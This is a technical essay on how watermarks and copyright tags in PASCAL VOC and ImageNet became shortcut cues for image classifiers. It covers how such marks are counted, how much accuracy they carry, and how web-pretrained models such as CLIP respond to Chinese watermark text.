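Everingham and colleagues searched Flickr with a list of keywords for each class. The 22 keywords for horses include general terms such as "horse" and "foal", but also equestrian sport terms such as "dressage" and "steeplechase". For each search they asked Flickr for 100,000 matches, downloaded one at random, and picked another keyword at random. They continued until they had 500,000 photographs across all classes. They did not limit how many photographs could come from one search, or filter by photographer.

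Choosing keywords at random favours large specialist accounts because it gives narrow searches the same weight as broad ones. Suppose an account has 500 photographs that match both "horse" and "dressage". If Flickr returns 100,000 matches for "horse" and 2,000 for "dressage", the account supplies 0.5% of the first set but 25% of the second.

The annotators may then have raised such an archive's share further by discarding photographs. They considered 44,269 of the photographs and kept 9,963, rejecting those that showed none of the twenty classes or that they could not label with confidence. Keywords such as "jump", "trial" and "stable" bring in many pictures without a horse, whereas nearly every picture from a horse archive has one. As an invented example, suppose an archive supplies 6 of every 100 photographs found with the horse keywords, and all 6 show a horse, but only 24 of the other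 94 do. The archive then supplies 6% of the photographs found but 20% of those that show a horse (6 of 30).

Timing could also have helped. Flickr listed recent uploads first, and the organisers searched in January 2007, so they collected unusually many pictures of Christmas trees. A batch of horse photographs uploaded that winter would also have appeared near the top of the results. For the 2008 edition, the organisers added a random date to each search, which should spread the pictures over more accounts. If later editions kept this change, it is a reason to expect fewer tags in VOC 2012, the edition used to train the neural network that did not respond to the tag.

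The organisers also removed duplicates and near duplicates, which are copies that differ only in compression or other small details. This leaves marks in place, because photographs of different horses are not near duplicates even if they have the same line of text in the corner.

Everingham and colleagues considered Flickr photographs very "unbiased" because no computer vision researcher had taken or selected them. Using them does avoid one problem with the 2006 edition, which included pictures taken specifically to show certain objects, so those objects tended to be large, well lit and central. But amateur and professional photographers have their own habits. Everingham and colleagues' later slides list the keyword searches as a known source of bias but don't mention marks.

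A single source can more easily dominate a small class. An archive that contributed 112 photographs of sheep would account for 58% of the 193 sheep photographs in VOC 2007, but 112 photographs of people would be less than 3% of the 4,015 in that class. Everingham and colleagues had trouble finding enough sheep and buses on Flickr. Towards the end of the annotation session, they told annotators to discard every picture without one of the rare classes.

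### How sellers' pictures entered the carton class

According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the ImageNet organisers searched several image search engines for all the synonyms of a class name. Because search engines return only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, the organisers also added broader terms and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

A Chinese search for cardboard boxes is likely to return pictures from companies that sell them. The watermarks fit this explanation, since Li and colleagues report that they name carton factories or the people to contact there. They are therefore sellers' marks, not those of a stock photo agency. A carton factory's mark appears mostly on pictures of cartons, whereas an agency's mark is spread over many classes because the agency sells pictures of many subjects.

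The carton watermarks come from several companies and have different wording, but they look alike, so networks can still learn them as one cue. They might look alike because the companies used the same sales platform. If so, many carton photographs should have the same domain name in the corner.

Some of the other classes that *Mark My Words* found sensitive to Chinese text, such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", are also goods that factories sell in bulk. If sellers' pictures are the main source of Chinese watermarks in ImageNet, the watermarks should be far more common in images of household goods than in images of the 120 dog breeds. Looking through a few dozen training images from each group would test this.

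The translated queries could plausibly have brought in the watermarked pictures, but this is unproven because an English search can also return pictures from Chinese companies. A record of which query found each watermarked picture would show whether they did.

The validation images make the story more complicated. The organisers collected them in the same way, yet none of the 50 validation cartons has the watermark. If only 10% of the cartons in a common pool were marked, the chance of drawing 50 unmarked ones would be

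0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%. Since many of the training cartons are marked, the two collections probably differed in some way. The search engines may have changed their results in the meantime, or the organisers may have used different engines.

### Common marks and uneven marks

A mark can be a shortcut only if it appears more often in some classes than in others, which is a separate matter from how common it is overall. The table shows three ways a mark could be distributed over a dataset the size of VOC 2007, which has 9,963 pictures, 561 of them with a horse. In each case, 112 of the horse pictures have the mark.

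| Where the mark appears | Marked pictures with a horse | Marked pictures without a horse | Share of all pictures marked | Chance that a marked picture shows a horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the horses and a fifth of all other pictures | 112 | 1,880 | 20.0% | 5.6% |
| A fifth of the horses and 112 other pictures | 112 | 112 | 2.2% | 50% |
| A fifth of the horses only | 112 | 0 | 1.1% | 100% |

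In the top row, every picture has the mark, so it doesn't help identify the 5.6% of pictures that show a horse. In the bottom row, the mark is almost 18 times rarer, but every picture with it shows a horse. The real dataset seems to be close to the bottom row. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the tags appear "distinctively" on horse images, though they give no count for the other classes.

A simple ratio measures the unevenness:

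unevenness = (share of the class that has the mark) / (share of all pictures that have the mark)

The ratio is 1 in the top row, 8.9 in the middle row and 17.8 in the bottom row. A marked picture is also that many times as likely to show a horse as a picture chosen at random.

The ratio needs to be read together with the share of the class that has the mark. If only one picture in the dataset has a certain mark, the ratio for its class is as high as possible, but a classifier gains almost nothing by learning that mark.

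The result also depends on which marks are counted as the same. Suppose twenty archives each supply a fifth of the pictures in a different class and put their own name in the corner. Counting pictures with any text in the corner would give 20% in every class and a ratio of 1, even though each name perfectly predicts its class. Counting each carton factory's watermark separately would cause the opposite error, because each one might be too rare to notice even though their shared appearance is common. Marks should be grouped by what the classifier treats as one cue, which insertion tests with different wordings can reveal.

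In VOC, a mark can also correlate with more than one label. If every tagged horse had a rider, the tag would predict "person" as reliably as "horse". But it would appear on less than 3% of the pictures of people, so using it would help a classifier much less with "person" than with "horse".

### The counts so far

Lapuschkin and colleagues estimate that approximately 20% of the horse images have the tag, which is about 112 of 561, or 1.1% of the whole dataset. If the true share is between 18% and 22%, the number is between 101 and 123.

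Li and colleagues say that many training images in the carton class have the watermark, but they don't say how many. The class has at most 1,300 training images, and probably close to that, because the average over all classes is 1,281. If 40% were marked, for example, that would be about 500 images.

*Mark My Words* incidentally provides an estimate of how common Chinese watermarks are across all ImageNet classes. From a set of 1,000 images, one per class, the researchers left out two that had these watermarks. This suggests a rate of 0.2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.02% to 0.7%. In the training set of 1,281,167 images, that would be about 2,600 marked images, with an interval of about 300 to 9,200.

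| Images | Mark | Images checked | Marked | Estimated number in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007, horses | copyright tag | all 561, apparently | about 20% | about 112 |
| ImageNet validation set, cartons | central Chinese watermark | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet training set, all classes | any Chinese watermark | 1,000 | 2 | about 300 to 9,200 |

The sample of 1,000 is weak evidence, partly because it yielded only two marked images. Whoever assembled the set may also have preferred clear, typical pictures, which would make watermarks rarer than in the full dataset. The interval accounts for chance but not for this kind of selection. The figure also excludes marks in other scripts, such as the names and web addresses of Western photographers.

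Above all, a sample of one picture per class cannot show whether the marks are spread evenly across classes or concentrated in a few. Each class contributes either one marked picture or none, whether half its pictures have a watermark or only one in a thousand does.

If we assume that 500 carton pictures have Chinese watermarks, they alone make up 0.04% of the training set, so the lower end of the interval, 0.02%, is too low. If the overall rate is 0.2%, cartons make up roughly a fifth of the pictures with Chinese watermarks. A picture with such a watermark would be about 200 times more likely to show a carton than a random picture. Still, four out of five watermarked pictures would show something else, which would help explain why other classes also respond to Chinese text. Even at an overall rate of 0.7%, about 6% of the watermarked pictures would show cartons, compared with 0.1% of all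 pictures.

Li and colleagues also found examples of watermarked cartons in LAION, a family of collections of captioned web pictures, but did not estimate a rate. One version of LAION has 400 million pictures and another has about 2 billion. LAION has no fixed classes, so measuring unevenness means comparing the watermark rate in pictures whose captions mention a carton with the rate in pictures whose captions do not. An overall watermark rate would not be enough, for the same reason as in the table of horses.

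None of these studies includes a full count of marks. The horse figure comes closest, but it is a rounded percentage for one of twenty classes. The ImageNet figure for all classes is an estimate from a small sample.

### Counting by eye

The best way to count marks in a small class is to look at every picture. At two seconds each, checking the 561 horse photographs takes about 19 minutes. Checking the whole ImageNet training set would take about 712 hours, or about 18 40-hour weeks.

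Looking through 50 pictures from each ImageNet class would take about 28 hours. If a mark appears on 10% of the pictures in a class, the chance that at least two of the 50 have it is 97%. Two is a sensible minimum because a mark only looks suspicious once it recurs. If the mark appears on 2% of the pictures, the chance falls to 26%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find marks as frequent as the horse tag, but it will miss many rarer ones.

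People also overlook marks, especially small print on a reduced picture. Having two people check the same pictures separately gives an idea of how many they miss. If one finds 40 marked pictures, the other finds 45, and 36 are on both lists, the estimated total is

40 × 45 / 36 = 50

Together they found 49, so they probably missed about one. The formula assumes that one person's chance of noticing a mark does not depend on whether the other noticed it. But a faint mark is hard for both to see, so the true total is likely to be higher than this estimate.

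#### Averaging the pictures of a class

Averaging all the pictures of a class is a quick way to check for marks in a fixed position. Ponce and colleagues show such averages for Caltech 101, an older object dataset. Many objects were still recognisable in the averages, which showed that they nearly always had the same position and pose. The averages for VOC 2006 were much more uniform.

This method would need changes to find a copyright tag. The Caltech pictures were reduced to 150 × 128 pixels before averaging, which would blur small letters beyond recognition. Keeping the full resolution and averaging portrait and landscape photographs separately would preserve more of the tag. It would probably still appear as a faint strip rather than readable text, because the letters do not line up exactly across pictures. An average can show where marks may be, but someone still has to count them.

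### Counting with software

Text recognition software can process millions of pictures. Unlike other automatic methods, it outputs the words, so a name or web address that recurs in one class points directly to a common source.

Errors in text-reading software are a bigger problem for measuring how unevenly marks are spread across classes than for measuring their overall rate. The software also picks up text that belongs to the scene, such as a shop sign, a book cover or the print on a cardboard box. These false detections are concentrated in certain classes, so they can look just like a mark that is more common in those classes. For example, the software can mistake a Chinese brand name on the side of a carton for a watermark. It may also miss the watermarks that matter most here, because thin, semi-transparent characters over a patterned surface are hard to read.

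A watermark detector is a classifier trained to separate marked pictures from unmarked ones, so it can learn to ignore printed boxes and shop signs. But when marks are rare, most of the images that even a good detector flags are unmarked. If 0.2% of the ImageNet training images had a Chinese watermark, a detector that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would correctly flag about 2,300 images and wrongly flag about 12,800. Only 15% of the flagged images would have a watermark.

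If the two error rates are known, a simple formula corrects the total:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, the detector flags 1.178% of the images. The formula gives (1.178 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 0.2%, which matches the true rate. But the result is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the researchers had measured that rate as 0.9%, they would have calculated 0.31%, which is more than 50% too high. Measuring a false alarm rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 unmarked images checked by eye.

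Inspecting the flagged pictures is easier and removes the false alarms. At two seconds each, the 15,000 or so in this example take a little over eight hours. To estimate how many marks the detector missed, researchers can add artificial watermarks to other pictures and see how many it finds. The artificial marks should be as faint as the real ones, or the detector will seem better than it is.

Networks trained on ImageNet already contain something like a watermark detector. *Mark My Words* found neurons, in DenseNet-161 and other networks, whose AUC for detecting Chinese characters was above 0.95 or below 0.05. An AUC of 0.95 is too low for counting rare marks. If the neuron's values follow bell curves of equal width for pictures with and without watermarks, a threshold that catches half of the watermarked pictures also flags about 1% of the others. If 0.2% of the pictures had watermarks,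 only one in eleven flagged pictures would have one. This is still about 45 times the rate in the whole dataset, so such a neuron could produce a useful shortlist for a person to check.

Relevance maps are less suitable for counting marked pictures. A cluster of maps contains the pictures on which the classifier used a mark and omits marked pictures on which it relied on something else, so the cluster's size measures reliance on the mark rather than how many pictures have it. Likewise, Anders and colleagues aim to quantify the ImageNet classes in which models show Clever Hans behaviour, not the number of watermarked images.

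### Counting sources

Another method is to count owners instead of marks. The VOC organisers downloaded each photograph's metadata along with the picture. Where the metadata identifies the account that uploaded a picture, a short program can list the largest contributors to each class. An account that supplied a fifth of the horse photographs would top the list, and someone could then check its pictures for a mark. The method fails when many accounts repost pictures from the same archive, or when many sellers use similar watermarks, as with the cartons.

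Bach and colleagues recommend using relevance maps while collecting data, so that researchers can add pictures until a mark no longer helps the classifier. Counting owners can begin earlier, because it does not require a trained classifier. It also lets researchers put all the pictures from one account into either the training set or the test set, so that a classifier that has learned the account's mark gets no benefit from it in the test.

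## How much accuracy a mark carries

A mark can affect a classifier's accuracy in three ways. It can raise accuracy on test images that carry it, as when the copyright tag helps the classifier find a horse. It can leave accuracy on unmarked images lower than it would otherwise be, because the classifier learned the mark instead of more about the object. It can also reduce accuracy when it appears on images of other classes, such as Chinese text across a goldfish.

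Removing the mark from the class's marked test images measures the gain in accuracy from the mark, and inserting it into images of other classes measures the loss. Measuring the shortfall on unmarked images requires comparing two classifiers on the same images, one that could learn the mark as a cue and one that could not.

### The gain on horses

For one class, the gain in recall is

gain = m × (r₁ − r₀)

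where m is the share of the class's test images that have the mark, r₁ is the recall on those images, and r₀ is the recall on the same images with the mark erased. Unmarked images do not appear in the formula because there is nothing to erase.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag on about a fifth of the horse photographs, so m is about 0.2. Removing the tag can lower recall on those photographs by at most 100 points, so the tag adds at most about 20 points to recall over all horse photographs. It would add that much only if the Fisher vector classifier found every tagged horse with the tag in place and none of them with the tag removed. If it found 90% of them with the tag and 50% without, the gain would be about 8 points.

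The 20 points are only an upper bound, because nobody has reported r₀ for all the tagged test photographs. Horses are one of twenty classes, so even the full 20 points would raise mean recall across all classes by just one point.

VOC reports AP, not recall, and AP depends on where the tagged horses stand in the ranking. Take a list of seven images in which T is a tagged horse, H a horse without a tag and N an image without a horse:

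T H H N H N H

The precision at the five horses is 1, 1, 1, 4/5 and 5/7, which gives a mean of 0.90. If erasing the tag moves T to last place, the list becomes

H H N H N H T

and the precision values are 1, 1, 3/4, 4/6 and 5/7, with a mean of 0.83. (VOC's formula with eleven recall levels gives 0.91 and 0.85.)

Last place in this illustrative list of seven is not very low. Suppose 83 more images without a horse follow the first seven, so that horses make up about 5.5% of the list, as they do in the VOC test set. The original ranking still scores 0.90, but if T drops to 90th place, the precision there is 5/90 and the mean falls to 0.69. The drop of 0.21 is slightly more than a fifth because a tagged horse at the top of the list also raises the precision at every horse below it. The limit of 20 points therefore holds for recall, but AP could fall by a little more.

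The published scores don't show how much accuracy came from the tag. In the comparison by Bach and colleagues, the neural network led the Fisher vector classifier by only 1.15 points of AP on horses, against an average of about 12 points on the other 19 classes. The tag may not account for this difference of 11 points, because the two classifiers were also nearly level on sofas and the Fisher vector classifier was slightly ahead on chairs, although nobody has reported a mark in either class.

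### Rounded corners and puzzle patterns

Numbers are available for both parts of the formula in one ImageNet case. In the class "stole", a kind of shawl, Anders and colleagues found a group of photographs with digitally rounded corners, apparently all by the same photographer. The corners entered the dataset in much the same way as an owner's mark, though they are not text or a logo. Some validation images have them too.

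Anders and colleagues filled in the corners on ten validation images, which lowered VGG-16's mean probability for "stole" by 17.6 percentage points. If those ten are all the affected images among the 50 in the class, then

gain = 10/50 × 17.6 ≈ 3.5 points

of mean probability. The gain in accuracy could be smaller or larger, because a lower probability changes the answer only if another class overtakes "stole". On average, the correct class dropped by less than one place in the network's ranking.

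The effect was far larger for some pictures of jigsaw puzzles. Many had the same digital pattern of interlocking pieces laid over them, and Anders and colleagues identified three variants of it. Removing two of the variants from validation images lowered the mean probability of "jigsaw puzzle" by more than 90 percentage points, while removing the third changed it by only 1.5.

They interpret the large drops as severe overfitting to a flaw in the dataset. That seems doubtful, since the lines between the pieces make a picture look like a jigsaw puzzle. Without them, a landscape puzzle becomes an ordinary landscape photograph, and the network's prediction should change. The gain formula makes sense only if the object is still in the picture after the mark is removed, as a horse or a carton would be.

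### Cartons and the missing watermark

None of the 50 validation cartons has the watermark, so m and the gain are both zero, however strongly ResNet-50 responds to the text.

This depends entirely on how the organisers collected the validation images. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, report that 43.8% of the carton training images have a watermark or web address. If the validation cartons had marks at the same rate, and each mark helped ResNet-50 as much as the text in ImageNet-W does, the gain would be

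0.438 × 40 ≈ 17.5 points

Its accuracy on cartons would then be about 66% instead of 48%, and the class would look much less unusual. The 66% is probably a slight overestimate, because some of the marked images may have only a web address in the corner.

Li and colleagues attribute ResNet-50's low accuracy on cartons, 48% against 76% over all classes, to the missing watermark. This is plausible but unproven, because cartons may simply be hard to recognise. A plain box has few distinctive features and resembles a crate, a packet or a safe. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, VGG-16 misclassified about 18% of unmarked photographs even when it had to choose only between cartons and four similar classes.

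The 48% figure is also imprecise, since it comes from 24 of 50 photographs and has a 95% interval of about 35% to 61%. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference from 76%, but that difference could be anywhere from 15 to 41 points.

The network still had plenty of unmarked cartons to learn from. If the class has close to 1,300 training images, about 730 of them have no watermark, roughly as many as the smallest ImageNet classes have in total. The network can classify these only by the box or its surroundings. It may still learn less from the marked images, because once it can classify them by the watermark, further training on them changes it little.

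A fair test would compare ResNet-50 with a copy trained on the same photographs with the watermarks erased. If the copy recognised 60% of the validation cartons, its accuracy on them would be 12 points lower than the original's.

### Retraining with watermarks on every class

Cleanly erasing hundreds of semi-transparent watermarks is difficult. Adding watermarks to images of other classes is much easier and also makes the mark less informative. If watermarks appear on images of goldfish, hens and brooms as well as cartons, a network that predicts "carton" whenever it detects a watermark will make many mistakes during training.

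Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, keeping the rest of the network fixed and laying watermarks over randomly chosen training images. For comparison, they retrained the last layer on ordinary images, and on images with altered textures or backgrounds. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Images used to retrain the last layer | Accuracy on ImageNet | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap |
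|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.39% | −25.40 | +30 |
| With random watermarks | 76.32% | −5.78 | +14 |
| With altered textures | 75.94% | −25.93 | +36 |
| With altered backgrounds | 76.03% | −25.01 | +36 |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell by 0.07 percentage points, or 35 images out of 50,000. The alterations unrelated to watermarks changed it by more than that, so the difference is too small to interpret. Making the watermark less useful evidently reduced accuracy very little, but it did not reveal an overall shortfall either.

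A shortfall on cartons could still exist. If the retrained network had recognised ten more of the validation cartons, overall accuracy would have risen by only 0.02 points, and a few mistakes on other classes would have hidden the improvement. Accuracy on the 50 unmarked cartons before and after retraining would be more informative.

Training with random watermarks had a much clearer effect on the accuracy loss on ImageNet-W, which fell from 25.40 to 5.78 points. Some of this improvement may not come from weakening the link between watermarks and cartons, because the new last layer was also trained on objects partly covered by text. Still, the remaining loss is about the same as English or Arabic text causes in an ordinary ResNet-50, which suggests that most of it comes from the watermark covering part of the object.

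The Carton Gap fell from 15 photographs to 7, so the link with cartons weakened but did not disappear. It may have persisted because the real watermarks were still in the training set. If the procedure marks half of all images at random, about 72% of cartons have a watermark, counting those that already had one, compared with 50% of images in other classes. The watermark is then still weak evidence for "carton", and using it can still help a network identify cartons. Features in the fixed layers that respond to both boxes and Chinese characters could also preserve the link.

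Li and colleagues also tested a more elaborate method, which trains separate last layers on several kinds of images, including watermarked, restyled and ordinary ones, and combines their outputs. They applied it to two vision transformers that had learned their features with MAE. Accuracy on ordinary images again barely changed, falling by 0.04 points for the smaller model and 0.11 for the larger. The Carton Gap shrank from +24 to +6 for the smaller model and from +22 to +12 for the larger. Because the method also changes textures and backgrounds, these results are weaker evidence about watermarks alone.

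### The garbage-truck experiment

Anders and colleagues used the same idea on a smaller problem and did find a difference on unmarked images. They took the garbage truck class, where they had found a yellow watermark, and four other ImageNet classes chosen at random, for a total of 6,500 training images and 250 validation images. They then made a copy of the training set with the yellow mark on every image, so that the mark no longer helps to identify a garbage truck.

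They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 on each version, then tested both networks on the original validation images and on copies that all have the mark.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary validation images | Accuracy with the mark on every image |
|---|---|---|
| Mark on some garbage trucks only | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Mark on all images of all five classes | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The shortfall in the first column is 1.6 points, and the loss in the top row is 1.8 points. The relevance maps fit this account. After ten rounds of training on the fully marked images, the network no longer relied on the watermark and increasingly used the truck's container, while the ordinary network still used the watermark.

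The validation set is too small for firm conclusions, though. It has 250 images, so each accounts for 0.4 points, and the shortfall is about four images and the loss four or five. Suppose the two networks disagreed on exactly four ordinary images and the fully marked version was right on all of them. If the networks were equally good, one or the other would still be right on all four one time in eight.

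The percentages also cannot come from a single pass over 250 images, since 98.2% of 250 is 245.5 and 99.8% is 249.5. They might be averages over two or more runs, which would make them a little more reliable, but repeated runs on the same photographs don't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of photographs.

It would also help to know which images the ordinary network got wrong. If the watermark caused the shortfall, the errors should be unmarked garbage trucks that the network failed to recognise. Missing four trucks out of 50 would be a shortfall of 8 percentage points for that class. If the errors were spread over the other four classes, the shortfall would more likely be due to the two networks ending up slightly different after training. Repeating the experiment several times on all 1,000 classes, and reporting the accuracy on garbage trucks separately, would distinguish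 the two explanations.

### The loss depends on where the mark appears

ImageNet-W puts text on every image, which rarely happens in practice. The result for a collection with fewer marks follows from a simple formula:

accuracy = (1 − q) × a₀ + q × a₁

If the marked images are a random selection, a classifier's loss in accuracy is the share of images with the mark multiplied by the loss when every image has it. ResNet-50 loses 26.7 points when every image has the text mark. It would lose about 0.05 points if 0.2% of images had it, which is too little to notice, and about 8 points on a shopping site where 30% of the pictures had it.

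Linhardt and colleagues use this formula to justify testing only the two extremes. They had ResNet-50 distinguish cartons from one similar class at a time (crates, envelopes or packets), using 100 validation photographs for each pair. They tested it twice on the same photographs, once with the mark on none of them and once with the mark on all of them. ResNet-50 did worse with the mark in all three comparisons.

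That difference understates the harm to the other class, because the mark also helps the network recognise cartons. Suppose the network recognises 45 of 50 cartons and 45 of 50 crates without the mark, but all 50 cartons and only 25 crates with it. Its overall accuracy falls by 15 points, from 90% to 75%, but its accuracy on crates falls by 40. Marking every image is therefore not the worst case, as Linhardt and colleagues acknowledge. Reporting accuracy separately for each class would avoid the problem.

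The share of training images with a mark is a poor guide to how much accuracy a classifier loses by relying on it. Linhardt and colleagues found only a small effect for the grey frame around 2.8% of the mountain bike images. In a collection of skin photographs, coloured patches appear next to only 1.5% of the moles in one class. Yet one of their methods for reducing reliance on the patches raised accuracy on marked images by more than 10 points, so the loss must have been considerable. The loss probably also depends on how easily a network can detect the mark and how hard the classes are to tell apart without it.

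#### Training on unmarked images

Retraining can also show how much of the lost accuracy is recoverable. In the test of VGG-16 on cartons and four similar classes, watermarks lowered accuracy by about six points, and retraining the last layer on watermarked images recovered 4.8 of them.

Training further on unmarked images is less dependable. Linhardt and colleagues retrained all layers of their networks on up to 700 clean images per class. On the skin photographs, this improved accuracy on clean images but left accuracy on marked ones almost unchanged. When no training image has the mark, a network's response to the mark causes no errors during training, so training does nothing to remove it. For cartons and envelopes, however, the same retraining gave the best results of any method they tried, on both marked and clean images.

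Their own method deliberately weakens the parts of a network that clean images do not use. In its simplest form, it multiplies the output of each neuron by

c = (mean of a²) / (mean of a² + λ)

where a is the neuron's activation on the clean images and λ sets the strength. A neuron that is never active on clean images gets a factor of zero, which would silence one that responds only to watermarks. With λ = 1, a neuron whose mean squared activation is 4 keeps 80% of its output.

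The method can reduce the accuracy lost to an unnoticed mark, but it also weakens features that are useful for rare but legitimate images. Linhardt and colleagues chose the strongest setting that lowered accuracy on clean images by no more than 5%. The method was worthwhile in most of their tests on cartons, where the mark causes a large loss. None of the methods improved accuracy on marked images of mountain bikes, probably because the mark had lowered it so little.

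### A mark on every training image

The largest shortfall comes from an experiment designed to make the network fail. In *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021) looked for ways to publish photographs that people can enjoy but that are useless for training a classifier. One of their methods watermarks every training image with its class number, in handwritten digits at half opacity. A corgi, for example, has 263 across it. The validation images have no watermarks.

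ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, stayed below 30% accuracy on the unmarked ImageNet validation images after training on images with these watermarks, but exceeded 50% after the same training on the originals. On CIFAR-10, the best result over several training settings was below 40% with the watermarks and above 70% without them. Training on watermarked images therefore lowered accuracy by more than 20 points on ImageNet and more than 30 on CIFAR-10.

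These networks could get every training label right by reading the digits, and they never saw an unmarked image of any class. But about four-fifths of the horse images have no tag and more than half of the carton images have no watermark, so a classifier has to recognise those some other way. Evtimov and colleagues varied the opacity of the watermarks but not the share of images that had them, so their results do not show how quickly the shortfall grows as the marked share of a class rises from a fifth to all of it. Training several networks with the mark on 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of one class, and testing them on unmarked images, would measure this.

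## Whether models trained on larger web datasets respond to watermarks

Most of the networks described so far learned from PASCAL VOC or from ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. Many newer vision models first learn from hundreds of millions or billions of web images. The added variety could weaken a shortcut, but a larger collection also contains more images with watermarks or copyright tags, and nobody can check them all by eye.

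In 2022, Li and colleagues included 15 models trained on larger web datasets in their ImageNet-W tests. Adding Chinese watermark text to the images lowered these models' accuracy by 3.1 to 7.9 points, compared with 26.7 for ResNet-50. Each of the 15 also recognised 3 to 15 more of the 50 carton photographs when the text was present.

### How CLIP matches a picture to a class name

The best known of these models is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million web pictures and their captions. It has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder. As *The perceptual primacy of feeling* explains, they learn together to match each picture with its own caption. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, write the similarity between a picture x and a text t as

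similarity = (x · t) / (‖x‖ × ‖t‖)

where x · t is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and ‖x‖ and ‖t‖ are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. If a picture has the list (3, 4), "carton" has (4, 3) and "goldfish" has (5, 0), the similarities are 24/25 = 0.96 and 15/25 = 0.6.

To classify a picture, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a carton", and CLIP chooses the text most similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes. If CLIP links Chinese text with cartons, it must therefore have learned this from the web pictures and their captions, not from ImageNet's labels.

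The other models use ImageNet's labels, but only after training on a larger collection. SWAG learned to predict the hashtags on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, and SEER learned from a billion unlabeled Instagram pictures. A model soup averages the weights of several fine-tuned copies of one model, in this case CLIP. A uniform soup includes every copy, while a greedy soup adds a copy only if it improves accuracy on held-out images.

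Two common ways to adapt these models to ImageNet are linear probing, which trains only a new last layer, and full fine-tuning, which adjusts every layer. Both use ImageNet's training images, including the watermarked images of cartons. The table gives all changes in percentage points.

| Model | Pretraining pictures | Training on ImageNet labels | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap | Rise in carton probability, all images | Rise in carton probability, cartons only |
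|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 | 400 million (OpenAI) | none | −4.4 | +12 | +0.01 | +1.75 |
| CLIP L/14 | 400 million (LAION) | none | −4.9 | +12 | +0.03 | +13.76 |
| CLIP H/14 | 2 billion (LAION) | none | −3.6 | +16 | +0.03 | +12.01 |
| CLIP G/14 | 2 billion (LAION) | none | −3.8 | +12 | +0.02 | +5.61 |
| Greedy soup B/32 | 400 million (OpenAI) | all layers | −6.5 | +16 | +0.35 | +23.87 |
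| Uniform soup B/32 | 400 million (OpenAI) | all layers | −7.9 | +24 | +0.32 | +23.87 |
| SEER RegNet | 1 billion | all layers | −6.5 | +18 | +0.56 | +24.26 |
| SWAG RegNet | 3.6 billion | last layer | −6.5 | +22 | +0.36 | +20.56 |
| SWAG RegNet | 3.6 billion | all layers | −4.5 | +30 | +0.49 | +26.03 |
| SWAG B/16 | 3.6 billion | last layer | −7.7 | +18 | +0.46 | +19.74 |
| SWAG B/16 | 3.6 billion | all layers | −5.4 | +24 | +0.45 | +25.95 |
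| SWAG L/16 | 3.6 billion | last layer | −5.7 | +6 | +0.23 | +9.72 |
| SWAG L/16 | 3.6 billion | all layers | −3.2 | +20 | +0.24 | +19.14 |
| SWAG H/14 | 3.6 billion | last layer | −4.9 | +8 | +0.19 | +12.80 |
| SWAG H/14 | 3.6 billion | all layers | −3.1 | +18 | +0.35 | +20.25 |

(G stands for giant, the largest size of vision transformer here.)

### Model size, training data and fine-tuning

SWAG allows the clearest comparison of model sizes because its three transformers were trained on the same pictures. With a linear probe, the accuracy loss shrinks from 7.7 points for the base model to 5.7 for the large one and 4.9 for the huge one. With full fine-tuning, it falls from 5.4 to 3.2 and 3.1. Of the two CLIP models trained on 2 billion pictures, however, the larger (giant) loses slightly more accuracy than the smaller (huge).

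The effect of the data is harder to isolate because the training methods also differ. RegNet loses 14.1 points of accuracy on ImageNet-W when trained only on ImageNet, 6.5 after SEER's pretraining and 4.5 after SWAG's with full fine-tuning. But MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, lost only 4.6 points with the B/16 transformer and no pictures from outside ImageNet. That is better than either version of SWAG's B/16 model, which was trained on 3.6 billion more pictures. A small loss on ImageNet-W therefore doesn't prove that web data helped.

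In all four SWAG pairs, the fully fine-tuned version loses about two points less accuracy than the linear probe, but its Carton Gap is larger by 6 to 14 points, or three to seven photographs.

A plausible reason is that a linear probe can use only the features that the model learned from Instagram, whereas full fine-tuning can also build or strengthen features that respond to the marked cartons in ImageNet. The rise in carton probability on carton photographs is also larger after full fine-tuning in every pair, on the original validation images and on the ten cartons of ImageNetV2. Image size could also contribute, because Li and colleagues tested some large models on inputs up to 518 pixels wide, which make thin characters sharper. A fair comparison would use the same input size for both versions.

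These results suggest that large-scale pretraining does not stop a model from relying on watermarks if it is later trained on marked pictures. The greedy and uniform soups both started from CLIP, but on ImageNetV2 they recognised five and six more of the ten cartons, respectively, with the text than without it.

### Marked cartons in LAION as an explanation

CLIP's zero-shot results need a different explanation. Li and colleagues found watermarked carton photographs in LAION and suggest that CLIP learned the shortcut from them. They call this the first real-world example of a shortcut in a billion-scale pretraining dataset.

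The explanation is plausible for the three CLIP models trained on LAION. The evidence for the fourth is indirect because OpenAI trained it on its own unpublished dataset. That dataset may well contain similar pictures, since it and LAION both come from the web.

If CLIP had learned that Chinese text means "carton", adding the text to a goldfish should make "carton" more likely. It barely does. Averaged over all 50,000 validation images, the carton probability rises by 0.01 to 0.03 points. Part of even this small rise comes from the cartons themselves. They make up a thousandth of the images, so for the H/14 model their 12.01-point rise contributes

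12.01 / 1,000 ≈ 0.012 points

of the 0.03. The remaining 0.018 points, spread over 49,950 other photographs, equal about nine photographs changing from no chance of "carton" to certainty. For ResNet-50, the same calculation gives about 3,750.

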